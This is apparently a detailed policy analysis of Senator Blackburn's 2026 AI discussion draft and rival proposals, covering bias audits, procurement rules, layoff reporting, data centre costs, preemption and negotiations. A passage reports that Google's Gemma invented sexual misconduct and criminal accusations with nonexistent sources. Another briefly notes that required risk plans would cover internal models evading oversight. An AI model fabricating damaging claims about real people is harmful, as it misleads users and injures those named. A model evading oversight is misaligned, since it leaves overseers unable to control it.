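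Both methods give numbers that an auditor could track from year to year, but they measure different things. People may see an accurate answer as slanted because they dislike it. A model that argues equally well for both sides may be misleading if the evidence strongly favours one. The results also depend on which questions the researchers choose, and Anthropic's results depend on a grader made by one of the companies being compared. Since Title VIII does not specify a method, two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

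Audits would be more reliable for systems that make decisions about people. To test a hiring tool, an auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the applicant volunteered for the College Republicans or the College Democrats. If the tool rejected many more Republicans, the auditor would have good evidence of bias. Title VIII is therefore better suited to hiring software than to the general-purpose chatbots that conservatives mostly complain about, many of which might not count as high-risk.

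### The free-speech objection to the audits

Blackburn (2025) set out her case in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 30 October 2025. Google's Gemma model had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news articles that did not exist. It also made up a criminal accusation against the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. A Google executive had told a Senate hearing that such "hallucinations" were a known problem, and the company later said it had built Gemma for developers, according to Fortune (2025). Blackburn instead saw a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", a phrase her office reused in its summary of Title VIII.

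Gemma's answers were false and damaging, but two examples cannot show a pattern of political bias. Showing one would require asking the same questions about many Republicans and Democrats and comparing how often the model invented accusations. Title VIII might not require that test, because a model that answers general questions about politicians is not obviously high-risk. Title VII, which covers damage to reputation, would give Blackburn a more direct remedy.

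Libertarian critics think the audits would let the government influence the output of AI systems. Nolan Brown (2025), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad As You Would Expect*, feared that political appointees would decide what counts as bias and that developers would adjust their models to please them. She was writing about the December outline and presumed that federal agencies would carry out the audits. The March draft assigns them to private auditors, which weakens her objection. But the FTC would still choose which systems need an audit and would receive the results, and companies that depend on its goodwill might change their models without being ordered to.

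The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that people are better served by competing models with different outlooks. It warns that the audits could hurt some of the people Blackburn wants to protect, such as religious groups that want chatbots reflecting their values. Cato says a chatbot made for Jewish users might have to produce antisemitic material to avoid discriminating by viewpoint. Cato overstates the draft's legal effect when it says Blackburn would compel companies to train their models in certain ways, since Title VIII requires only an audit and a report. But its examples show why "viewpoint discrimination" is a poor test for a product that is meant to have a viewpoint.

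The First Amendment would be a serious obstacle if Congress went further and required companies to correct political bias. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. A reporting requirement is easier to defend, but a company could still argue that the government was pressuring it to change lawful speech.

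Blackburn has not answered these critics in detail. In an April 2026 essay, her office said the bill would make AI platforms promote "viewpoint diversity—not censorship". A supporter quoted in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* said it would ensure that AI "isn't weaponized to silence lawful viewpoints". Both statements are about censorship by AI companies. That concern is a reason to want more information about how the companies' models behave, but it does not address the fear that the FTC would misuse that information. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring auditors to publish their methods and results, so that outsiders could check both the companies and the FTC.

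### The order against "woke AI" in federal agencies

Title XVI concerns only what the government buys. It would write into law *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025. In the order, Trump said the government should be slow to regulate how privately sold AI models work, but must not itself buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of his examples was a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. Title XVI respects the distinction between regulating private models and buying them, but Title VIII does not fit it well, because it would make private companies pay for political audits.

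Under Title XVI, agencies could buy only large language models developed in accordance with "unbiased artificial intelligence principles". The draft lists seven:

- truthful answers to requests for facts or analysis;
- priority for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity;
- admitting uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory;
- ideological neutrality;
- nonpartisanship;
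- no manipulation in favour of "an ideological dogma, such as diversity, equity, and inclusion";
- no deliberately coded political judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

A vendor could satisfy the last four principles by disclosing the instructions it gives the model, its test results or similar documents. It would not normally have to reveal the model's weights. This is a sensible compromise, because an agency can check a document more easily than it can prove that a model is neutral. Disclosure would not satisfy the first three principles. Since every language model makes factual mistakes, the government's guidance would have to allow for technical limits.

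Congress would make the neutrality rule permanent without settling what neutrality means. The rule's only example of an ideological dogma is one that conservatives oppose, but "such as" leaves the list open and the White House would write the guidance, so a later administration could apply the same words to a doctrine favoured by the right.

**Contract terms.** The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, would have 120 days after enactment to issue the guidance. New contracts would then have to require compliance with the principles. If a model did not comply, the vendor would get a reasonable period to fix it. If the agency then ended the contract, the vendor would have to pay the decommissioning costs. Agencies would add these terms to existing contracts where practicable.

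If a benefits agency cancelled a contract for an AI assistant that helps staff answer letters from the public, the vendor would clearly have to pay to remove the assistant from the agency's computers. The draft does not specify whether the vendor would also have to pay for retraining staff or installing a replacement, which could cost far more. A small vendor might not bid if it could not estimate that risk.

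Much of this was already happening. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo issued on 11 December, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and create a way for staff to report biased outputs. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its contracting staff in May. But the memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it, and a new president could revoke the July order. Title XVI would remove both possibilities, so it codifies the July order in the ordinary sense. The bill does not do this for the December order.

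Title XVI is also less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than Title VIII, because the government has more freedom in choosing products for its own use than in regulating private speech. OMB could make exceptions for national security systems, where an agency might want a model to deceive an adversary.

### Quarterly reports on jobs affected by AI

Title II would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department how AI had affected their American workforce. Within 180 days of enactment, the department would also have to decide which private companies to include, based on factors such as workforce and revenue. Each report would be due within 30 days of the end of the quarter and would count:

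- employees laid off, and independent contractors whose contracts the company cancelled or did not renew;
- employees and contractors hired;
- posts the company had decided not to fill;
- employees and contractors it had retrained.

The department would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of each quarter's end. Every second quarter, it would also analyse AI's net effect on jobs. The draft provides for confidential procedures for private companies but not for public ones, so investors and unions might be able to see each public company's figures.

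**Attributing a layoff to AI.** A company would have to report a layoff due "in whole or in part" to AI replacing or automating the employee's functions. Suppose an insurer lays off 50 of its 200 claims handlers. A new AI tool writes letters that used to take up a third of their time, but the insurer has also lost customers and moved some work abroad. If the tool contributed to the decision about all 50, the insurer should report 50. But it might report only 20 if it believes it would have laid off the other 30 anyway, or even none, arguing that the lost business alone would have forced the cuts.

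The words "in part" favour the highest figure, but then a layoff that AI barely influenced would count as much as one it wholly caused. The total would therefore measure layoffs involving AI rather than jobs eliminated by it. The Labor Department could improve the figures by using its power to request other information, such as asking companies to separate layoffs due mainly to AI from the rest and to explain how they decided.

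Other wording would make the categories inconsistent. If a software company dismissed its event planners to save money for AI chips, it would not have to report the layoffs, because AI had not taken over the planners' work. If the planners resigned and the company left their posts empty for the same reason, it might have to report the posts, because the rule on unfilled posts requires only a reason related to AI. That rule covers only posts that someone held during the quarter. If an employee left in March and the company decided in May to let AI do the job, neither quarter's report would clearly include the post. The reports would omit jobs that a growing company never created because it had AI.

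Companies would also have reasons to slant their answers. A company that wanted to impress investors might credit AI with savings from ordinary cost-cutting, while one that feared a union dispute might blame the economy. The Labor Department would struggle to prove either wrong, because the answer depends on why managers made a decision.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The draft does not specify whether a report that omits 50 layoffs is one violation or 50, or whether an honest mistake counts. The Labor Department "or any other person" could sue. The penalty would go to the Treasury, but a successful plaintiff would recover legal fees. A court could approve a settlement only if it required compliance. In federal court, someone with no stake would probably fail, because the Constitution requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury. A union that needed the missing figures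 would have a better chance.

### Who would pay for data centres' power

The December outline from Senator Blackburn's office would have required data centre operators to pay "the full cost of all energy and water infrastructure" they needed, with no effect on other customers' bills. Title XI of the March draft replaces that duty with agreements between companies and the Energy Department. Latham & Watkins notes that this approach follows the administration's ratepayer protection pledge.

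| | December outline | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Direct legal duty | Agreement that the company may refuse |
| Size of data centre | No minimum stated | At least 20 megawatts |
| Electricity | Full cost of infrastructure | New supply and grid upgrades |
| Water | Full cost of infrastructure | Not covered |
| Consequence of refusing | Not stated | Possible loss of federal incentives |

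Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. Title XI covers private companies that run a data centre of that size or plan to within five years, but not centres that serve major federal agencies. A company that signed an agreement would commit to:

- building or buying enough new electricity to meet its added demand, and paying the full cost;
- paying for the power lines and other grid upgrades its data centres need;
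- negotiating separate electricity rates with utilities and state governments;
- hiring local people and setting up training programmes;
- making its backup generators available during shortages, whenever possible.

When a utility builds a power line for one large customer, it may spread the cost across everyone's bills. If the customer then closes its data centre early, households can be left paying for a line that nobody needs. Under the commitments in Title XI, the data centre company would pay for the line. Households could still face higher bills if data centres pushed up the price of fuel or wholesale electricity.

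A company that refused an agreement could still build. It would lose federal support only if the Energy Secretary had decided that an agreement with it was necessary to protect other customers. The Secretary would then choose which loans, grants, tax incentives, land incentives or other help to withhold, and publish the decision. The Secretary could choose something trivial. Losing a federal loan guarantee could badly hurt a developer that relied on it, but a rich technology company that needed no federal help would lose little by refusing an agreement.

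Blackburn's April essay describes a tougher bill than the draft she had published. It says data centre operators would have to pay the full cost of energy and water infrastructure, and would lose federal incentives if they passed costs on to consumers. The draft does not mention water, and it penalises companies for refusing an agreement but not for breaking one. The government might be able to sue over broken commitments, but Title XI sets no fine for them. The essay also says the bias audits would cover protected characteristics in general, as the December outline did.

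The voluntary approach has one legal advantage. State regulators normally set electricity rates, and a federal promise of "no impact on ratepayers" would have intruded on that power. Title XI avoids this by leaving the rates to negotiation with the states. But a town that had to enlarge its waterworks for a new data centre would have to recover the cost under state or local rules, or charge its residents.

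## The White House framework and the response to the draft, March to May 2026

On 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn released her draft, the administration published the recommendations to Congress that Trump had requested in his December order. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a four-page list in seven parts, with no bill text. Latham & Watkins calls it a non-binding "wish list".

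### What the administration asked for

The last part concerns state law. The administration wants Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase it does not define, and to stop states from:

- regulating AI development, which it considers inherently interstate and a matter of foreign policy and national security;
- unduly burdening people's use of AI for something they could lawfully do without it;
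- penalising a developer because someone else used its model unlawfully.

A ban on regulating development would probably override California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The rule on lawful use would cover laws like Colorado's 2024 act. Banks can legally judge loan applications without AI, but the Colorado act would have required those that used AI for this to carry out impact assessments and meet a duty of care.

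Under the framework, states would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that prevent fraud and protect consumers and children. They would also keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and their rules for their own use of AI. The exception for child safety laws looks narrower than in the December order, in which Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting such laws. The White House now ties the exception to generally applicable law and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as an example. A law written for chatbots, such as California's SB 243, might not qualify. Steptoe lists child safety laws among those the framework would preserve, but does not mention this limit.

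Two of the recommendations could also conflict. For example, the victim of a shooting might sue a chatbot developer for negligence because its chatbot encouraged the gunman. States could continue to enforce negligence law because it is generally applicable, but the lawsuit would make the developer pay for someone else's crime. The administration did not explain which recommendation should take priority, or whether compensation counts as a penalty.

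The framework would place few duties on companies. AI services that minors are likely to use would need a commercially reasonable way to establish users' ages, such as a parent's confirmation, and features that reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Many of the other recommendations would help companies or restrain the government. Congress would create regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. It would also open federal data for AI training, speed up permits for data centres and give small businesses grants and tax incentives. People could seek redress from the federal government if an agency tried to dictate an AI platform's answers.

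### How the draft differs

| Subject | White House framework | March draft |
|---|---|---|
| State regulation of AI development | Congress should forbid it | States could continue, unless a law conflicts with a specific federal rule |
| State laws left standing | Generally applicable laws, zoning, and rules for a state's own use of AI | Nearly all existing laws, including stricter ones on child safety and chatbots |
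| Developer liability | No "open-ended liability" in child protection rules; no state penalties for other people's unlawful use | Duty of care for chatbot developers; right to sue over almost any AI system |
| Fair use | Courts should decide | Training without permission is not fair use |
| Section 230 | Not mentioned | Repealed after two years |
| New regulatory powers | No new rulemaking body; existing regulators and industry standards | No new rulemaking body, but new powers for existing agencies and compulsory testing |
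| Children | Parental controls, age checks and safety features | Duty of care for platforms; age checks for all chatbot users; no AI companions under 18 |
| Energy costs | Data centres should not raise household bills; faster permits | Agreements on costs that companies may refuse |

The draft and the framework cover many of the same subjects and agree on some. Both would protect people from unauthorised digital replicas, with exceptions for parody and news, and both aim to protect households from higher electricity bills. The law firm Alston & Bird says the draft "generally reflects the priorities" of the framework, with notable differences on copyright, developer liability and Section 230.

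The draft and the framework differ more on state law than on any of those points. Trump's main request in the December order was a national standard that displaces state AI laws, but the draft would displace very few. In April, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said the draft would address "the six key objectives" of the framework, but the framework has seven, and the office left out preemption. Blackburn called for "one rulebook" in the same press release, so she may have seen preemption as part of the whole package rather than a separate goal, although her draft would not create a single rulebook.

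The White House said it believes AI training does not violate copyright law, but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts. Title XV of the draft would instead resolve it in favour of copyright owners. The administration did suggest letting creators negotiate licences collectively without breaking antitrust law, an idea Blackburn had dropped after December.

The draft comes closer to the administration's position on regulators, because it relies mainly on the FTC and existing departments. But Section 603 of the text on Blackburn's Senate site requires the Energy Department's plan for permanent oversight of advanced AI to suggest any changes needed to carry it out, "such as" a new office or "a new agency". On censorship, the White House wants to stop officials from pressuring AI companies over content, whereas under Title VIII the FTC would receive a yearly report on the political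 bias of high-risk systems. None of the draft's 17 titles creates the remedy against government censorship that the administration requested.

Blackburn's draft therefore carries out many of the president's goals, as she claims, but not his main instructions on state law and copyright. The differences are only partly due to her releasing the draft before the White House published its framework. A month later, her office was still promoting the March text as a way to "accomplish the goals" in the framework. Steptoe calls her bill "more prescriptive, more enforcement-oriented" than the framework.

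### Blackburn's talks with the White House and Cruz

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on the day she released the draft, Blackburn said, "The president asked me to take a shot at drafting this," and described it as a guide to where discussions should start, according to Roll Call. She later told Mitchell that she had spoken directly with Trump while preparing the draft and had consulted people in the White House. When Roll Call asked the White House about the proposal, a spokesperson mentioned "productive conversations with legislators" but did not address it directly. Trump may well have asked Blackburn for a draft without promising to support it.

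She told Mitchell that the bill would need "additions and subtractions" to pass both chambers, and that she hoped Congress would enact a framework by the autumn. Her two red lines were the GUARD Act and the Senate version of KOSA, which includes a duty of care.

Both red lines are hard to reconcile with the framework. The administration warned against "open-ended liability" in child protection, and KOSA would make platforms take reasonable care to prevent harms as varied as anxiety and gambling. The GUARD Act requires a reliable check of every chatbot user's age, which a parent's confirmation would probably not satisfy. Blackburn argues that recent verdicts against social media companies in New Mexico and Los Angeles answer the objection that a duty of care violates free speech. The verdicts support her view that platform design can harm children, but they do not settle how the First Amendment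 applies to a new federal duty.

Her red lines did not include the titles on copyright, product liability, federal testing or Section 230. Section 230 already looked like a weak point. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that senators of both parties at the same hearing seemed hesitant to repeal it completely.

Blackburn also needed support from Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would handle much of the package. Her office gave him a copy of the draft before releasing it, but Axios reported that his position was unclear. In April Blackburn said he had committed to moving KOSA forward soon. That commitment did not cover the whole draft, which offered little of the preemption he had sought in 2025, and Cruz could advance KOSA without the other titles. Even his full support might not have been enough, because several committees could claim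 jurisdiction over parts of the bill.

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that KOSA and the GUARD Act might have enough support to pass both chambers as separate bills. He expected House leaders to try to remove the draft's substantive rules in exchange for broad preemption and minimal child safety standards. The framework itself would be hard to get through Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Heads for Uphill Battle in Uncertain Congress* (2026).

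### The endorsements of 22 April

On 22 April, Blackburn's office published a list of 22 organisations and one individual, a former FBI agent, that it said supported the draft. Statements from some of those listed were not full endorsements. The Motion Picture Association, for example, praised Blackburn's commitment to the creative economy and said it looked forward to working with her, but did not say it supported the draft. No AI developer was on the list.

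**Creators.** Ten of the organisations represent writers, musicians, publishers or film companies. Title XV would write into law what many copyright owners were trying to win in court. The National Music Publishers' Association said the bill would protect songwriters from "fake fair use arguments". The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, wrongly claimed that courts had "made clear" that AI training requires a licence, when trial judges had reached different results.

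Four organisations emphasised protecting children online. Maurine Molak, who co-founded the parents' group ParentsSOS after losing her 16-year-old son, called KOSA "the gold standard" and welcomed its combination with new AI rules. The head of Wired Human blamed Section 230 for nearly three decades of harm to families. These supporters had the least reason to worry about negotiations, because Blackburn had made KOSA and the GUARD Act non-negotiable.

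**Conservative groups.** Four more supporters combined concern for families with distrust of large technology companies. One was the Article III Project, whose founder, Mike Davis, coined the "4 Cs", according to Lennett. In the *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, Davis said the bill "delivers exactly what President Trump directed". He also praised it for requiring companies to get consent before training on artists' work, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's request that Congress leave that question to the courts. Another group, the Alliance for a Better Future, praised the draft for handling preemption "with care".

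**AI safety.** The remaining four organisations were the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network welcomed the Energy Department's tests for loss of control and use by adversaries. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called the provisions on testing, accountability and jobs "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation".

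AI safety groups had opposed the 2025 moratorium because it would have blocked state safety rules without replacing them with federal ones. Blackburn's draft would add federal testing and liability while leaving the California and New York laws in force, so these groups could support it without giving up state protections. Her December outline would have been harder for them to support, because Section 4 would have displaced both laws.

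The safety groups' support still carried a risk because Blackburn had not committed to keeping federal testing or product liability in the bill. If she dropped them to win votes and accepted the White House's position on state law, the groups would have helped launch a bill that weakened the rules they wanted to protect. They could limit that risk by making their support conditional on keeping those titles.

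### Objections from industry and free-market groups

The day after the draft's release, David Williams, president of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, said it was at odds with Trump's AI policy. In *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026), he supported a single national standard but compared Blackburn's approach to "the failed policies of Europe". He also said KOSA's duty of care covered "undefined harms", but Title IV lists the harms. The criticism fits Title I better, since it would require chatbot developers to guard against any reasonably foreseeable harm to users. Williams called the patchwork of state laws "an existential threat" to the industry, so it should have mattered more to him that the draft would leave most of it in place, but he did not raise that objection.

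Omaar (2026), in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, called the draft a "mood board" for grievances against large technology companies. Omaar works at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation. She argued that American policy on new technology should be "permissive by default, targeted where necessary", and that combining flawed bills made them worse. The draft's titles do overlap, since a single chatbot failure could lead to claims under both Title I and Title VII. Her suggestion that Congress build on bipartisan proposals instead is less persuasive, because Blackburn took most of the draft from bipartisan bills.

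The most detailed criticism is the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), published on 9 April. The think tank supports federal testing of AI models but wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to do it through voluntary agreements. It sees no reason for a second programme at the Energy Department, and it fears that giving the department model weights would create another place for foreign spies to steal them. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions into the department's systems between 2010 and 2014, and says that in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons.

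This is a strong objection to letting the department collect weights without specific security rules, but a weaker one to compulsory testing, because Title VI requires developers to hand over material only on request. The department could test a model on the developer's own computers without asking for the weights. Congress could write that limit into the bill.

On copyright, the Foundation for American Innovation focuses on the rule that AI output infringes if it "derives from" copyrighted works. Courts normally require the two works to be substantially similar, but everything a language model writes derives from its training data in some sense. The foundation concludes that the rule would make virtually every major AI model illegal. A court might avoid that result by reading "derives from" in light of copyright law's existing concept of a derivative work, which must use protected expression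 from the original. But the draft does not include that limit, and few developers would want to rely on a judge to add it.

The foundation also objects that Title VII would create a federal right to sue over defective AI, a subject usually left to state law. It cites *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), in which the Supreme Court held that there is no "federal general common law". That decision limits the law that federal judges can create, so it does not make Title VII, which Congress would enact, unlawful. The foundation does praise the title's requirement that foreign developers appoint a US agent, because serving legal papers on a company in China can be very slow.

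Another free-market group, the R Street Institute, welcomed the White House framework as "a sensible basis for AI governance". Its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* is about the framework, not Blackburn's draft.

### Civil liberties groups and state officials

Nolan Brown, Blackburn's sharpest free-speech critic, had responded to the December outline. She wrote in the libertarian magazine Reason that it combined "nearly every bad tech policy idea of the past half-decade", including changes to Section 230 and new limits on sexual content online. The March draft gave her more to object to because it would repeal Section 230 outright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology had raised their concerns about age checks and censorship in response to children's safety bills, not Blackburn's package. Those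 concerns also apply to the draft wherever it copies duties from those bills.

State officials mostly addressed preemption in general. Lennett reports that in early March, before the draft came out, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" by his administration's interference in state AI legislation. In February the administration had opposed a Utah bill that would have required AI developers to publish safety and child protection plans. The lawmakers' objection applies much more strongly to the framework than to Blackburn's draft. A ban on state regulation of AI development could block a law like the one proposed in Utah, while nothing in the draft would stop developers from publishing such plans.

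### The GUARDRAILS Act

On 20 March, the day the White House published its framework, House Democrats introduced a bill to protect state AI laws, the *GUARDRAILS Act*, which would repeal the December order. Its lead sponsor, Don Beyer of Virginia, accused the administration of trying to get rid of state AI laws without offering adequate federal protections, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. That criticism would not apply to Blackburn's draft, which would add federal rules and leave most state ones in force.

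Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced a companion bill the following week. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Senator Chris Murphy's office, says the bill is meant to keep states from losing federal funds for passing "commonsense safeguards around AI". Repeal would remove the order's funding conditions and its instruction to create a litigation task force. The Justice Department would keep its ordinary power to sue states, and a later Congress could still preempt their laws.

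One of the repeal's Senate cosponsors was Chris Coons of Delaware, according to Capitol Releases. Coons is also the lead sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn included in her draft as Title XII. Blackburn promised to codify the December order, but her draft contains neither its task force nor its funding conditions, so Congress could pass her bill, including the NO FAKES Act, and still repeal the order. Trump would almost certainly veto the repeal, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

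## Rival bills and the fate of the draft, June to December 2026

Senator Marsha Blackburn appears never to have formally introduced the March draft. It had no bill number or committee when Roll Call described it on 19 March, and her office still called it a discussion draft on 22 April. She only published it in March, though some accounts say she "introduced" it then. The Senate normally refers a bill to committee after a senator introduces it, so no committee had a formal text to amend or vote on. In April she told Mitchell (2026) that the draft was "the vehicle that is set to travel forward at committee". By June she was negotiating with the White House over a much smaller package.

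### Blackburn's election as governor

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee on 3 November 2026 with 45.5% of the vote, against 43% for the Democrat, Jerri Green, as Skinner reports in *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (2026). An independent took 9.3%.

Blackburn is expected to resign from the Senate moments before her inauguration on 16 January 2027, according to *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement* (Motycka). Tennessee's governor fills Senate vacancies, so if she left earlier, the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, would choose her successor. She wants to make the choice herself, according to *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate* (Rau, 2026). The appointee will serve until the election of November 2028. Skinner lists Representative Tim Burchett and Glenn Jacobs, a former county mayor, among the possible choices.

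Her new job also changes her stake in preemption. Duball (2026) points out in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that as governor she could sign the kind of state AI bills she had been trying to restrain in Washington. The March draft would leave Tennessee free to pass stricter rules for children's online safety and chatbots, but a broader federal law might not.

### The Great American AI Act

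On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a rival discussion draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two other members from each party. Developers of the most advanced models would accept federal safety duties, and states would lose the power to set their own. Blackburn had offered this bargain in December but dropped it by March.

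For three years, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Representative Obernolte's office adds that generally applicable laws and common law remedies would survive, so someone injured by a chatbot could still sue for negligence.

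Trahan's office identified several laws the bill would affect, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the watermark provisions of the state's AI Transparency Act. The office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, although the bill's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The word does describe one difference from ordinary preemption, because state attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards, although they could not enforce stricter state ones.

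A federal deadline would replace New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It would be 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

AB 2013 would fare worse, because the official summary describes no federal duty to replace it. Developers would have to publish a report when they release a frontier model, covering matters such as its intended use and risk assessments, but the summary does not list training data among the report's contents. A novelist in California would lose one way to find out what a model was trained on, and the draft has no equivalent to the subpoenas in Title XIII of Blackburn's bill.

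Development would also be hard to distinguish from use. A state might, for example, require companies to test a chatbot for harmful advice about suicide before offering it to teenagers. The state could argue that it was regulating who may use the product, while the developer could argue that testing and retraining a model are part of developing it. For three years, whether such a law survived might depend on which argument a judge accepted.

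**Duties on developers.** The main duties would apply to "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. These companies would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would have to cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

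Each of these developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Twice a year, the auditor would check whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Without the second check, a company could comply by writing an undemanding plan and following it. The auditor would send its findings to the center and could refer violations to the US Attorney General or to participating states. Unlike Title VI of Blackburn's draft, the House draft would not make a developer wait for federal testing before releasing a model.

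The company would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The draft also protects auditors from claims over losses caused by models they have examined. The main safeguard is the center's power to revoke an auditor's licence for lacking independence or using obsolete methods, but that depends on the center being capable. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the center through fiscal 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government rates. However, the center's director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

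The center's powers and the limits on the states would both end three years after enactment. If Congress renewed neither, states could regulate model development again, but the federal licensing of auditors would apparently stop.

**Jobs.** The House draft takes a simpler approach to AI layoffs than Title II of Blackburn's bill. Large employers must already give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor", the draft would require the notice to describe the technology and estimate what percentage of the job losses it caused. An insurer that cut 50 jobs partly because of a new AI tool could therefore attribute only some of the cuts to AI, while Title II would count every layoff in which AI played any part. The House draft would not cover the smaller layoffs and unfilled posts that Title II is meant to cover.

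Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. He also said it would prevent state lawmakers from addressing emerging harms. He was right about model development but overstated the effect, because states could still regulate harmful uses of AI. His group had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had endorsed Blackburn's draft, liked the House draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". NetChoice, a technology industry group, was generally supportive but objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

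### The White House offer

Four days after the House draft appeared, Fischer and Flynn reported that the White House was negotiating a different deal, in which it would support the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements if Congress preempted some state AI laws. Blackburn was leading the talks. Her support, which the administration had not previously had, mattered because she had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium.

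KOSA and the NO FAKES Act were already Titles IV and XII of Blackburn's draft. Most of the other titles do not appear in accounts of the deal, including those on copyright, product liability, federal testing and the repeal of Section 230. According to *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), the GUARD Act, one of her two red lines in April, was also missing from the package in mid-June, and family groups were still lobbying to add it. The package had gained the App Store Accountability Act. When the AI safety groups endorsed the March draft, they took the risk that a deal would leave out much of it.

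Blackburn's spokesperson said the deal was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". Her office described it as "subject-matter" preemption, according to the James Madison Institute. Mitchell reports that Blackburn intended to limit the preemption to matters related to the child safety bills in the package.

Even a clause that covers few subjects can remove all state power over them. The March version of KOSA lets states give minors greater protection than federal law does. A clause displacing every state law on the same subject would take that power away. It could override state rules on children's use of social media even if it left frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53 untouched.

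White House staff had described something similar to child safety groups in early June. People familiar with the meeting told Mitchell that the discussion included preempting state age verification and parental consent rules for social media, and state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and the administration had no position on the proposals.

Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies said his group would oppose any deal that preempted more than it protected. Another advocate was alarmed that Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package. Meta's reported reasons were preemption and the app store bill, which could shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google. Meta's reported change of position fits the concern that the package would burden it less than the state laws it replaced, though it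 does not prove that the package is weak.

The James Madison Institute, by contrast, wanted relief from state AI laws but objected to accepting KOSA and age checks in exchange. It called preemption won in this way "a Pyrrhic victory, paid for with Americans' freedom to speak online". The bill could not satisfy both groups of critics. Narrowing the preemption clause would make the deal less valuable to supporters of a national AI standard, while weakening KOSA would remove child safety groups' reason to accept any preemption.

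| | March draft | House draft, 4 June | Blackburn's June package |
|---|---|---|---|
| State frontier safety laws | Remain in force | Displaced for three years | Remain, on Blackburn's account |
| Stricter state child safety laws | Remain in force | Remain if they regulate use | Disputed |
| KOSA | Included | Not included | Included |
| NO FAKES Act | Included | Not included | Included |
| Duties on frontier developers | Federal testing before release | Published plans, incident reports and audits | None reported |

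In the June and July talks, administration officials disagreed over how much state law a deal should displace, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Blackburn said the White House had signalled support for KOSA's duty of care. But on 29 June, the House passed its own children's package without that duty. Blackburn and Senator Blumenthal called the package "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), published by Blackburn's office.

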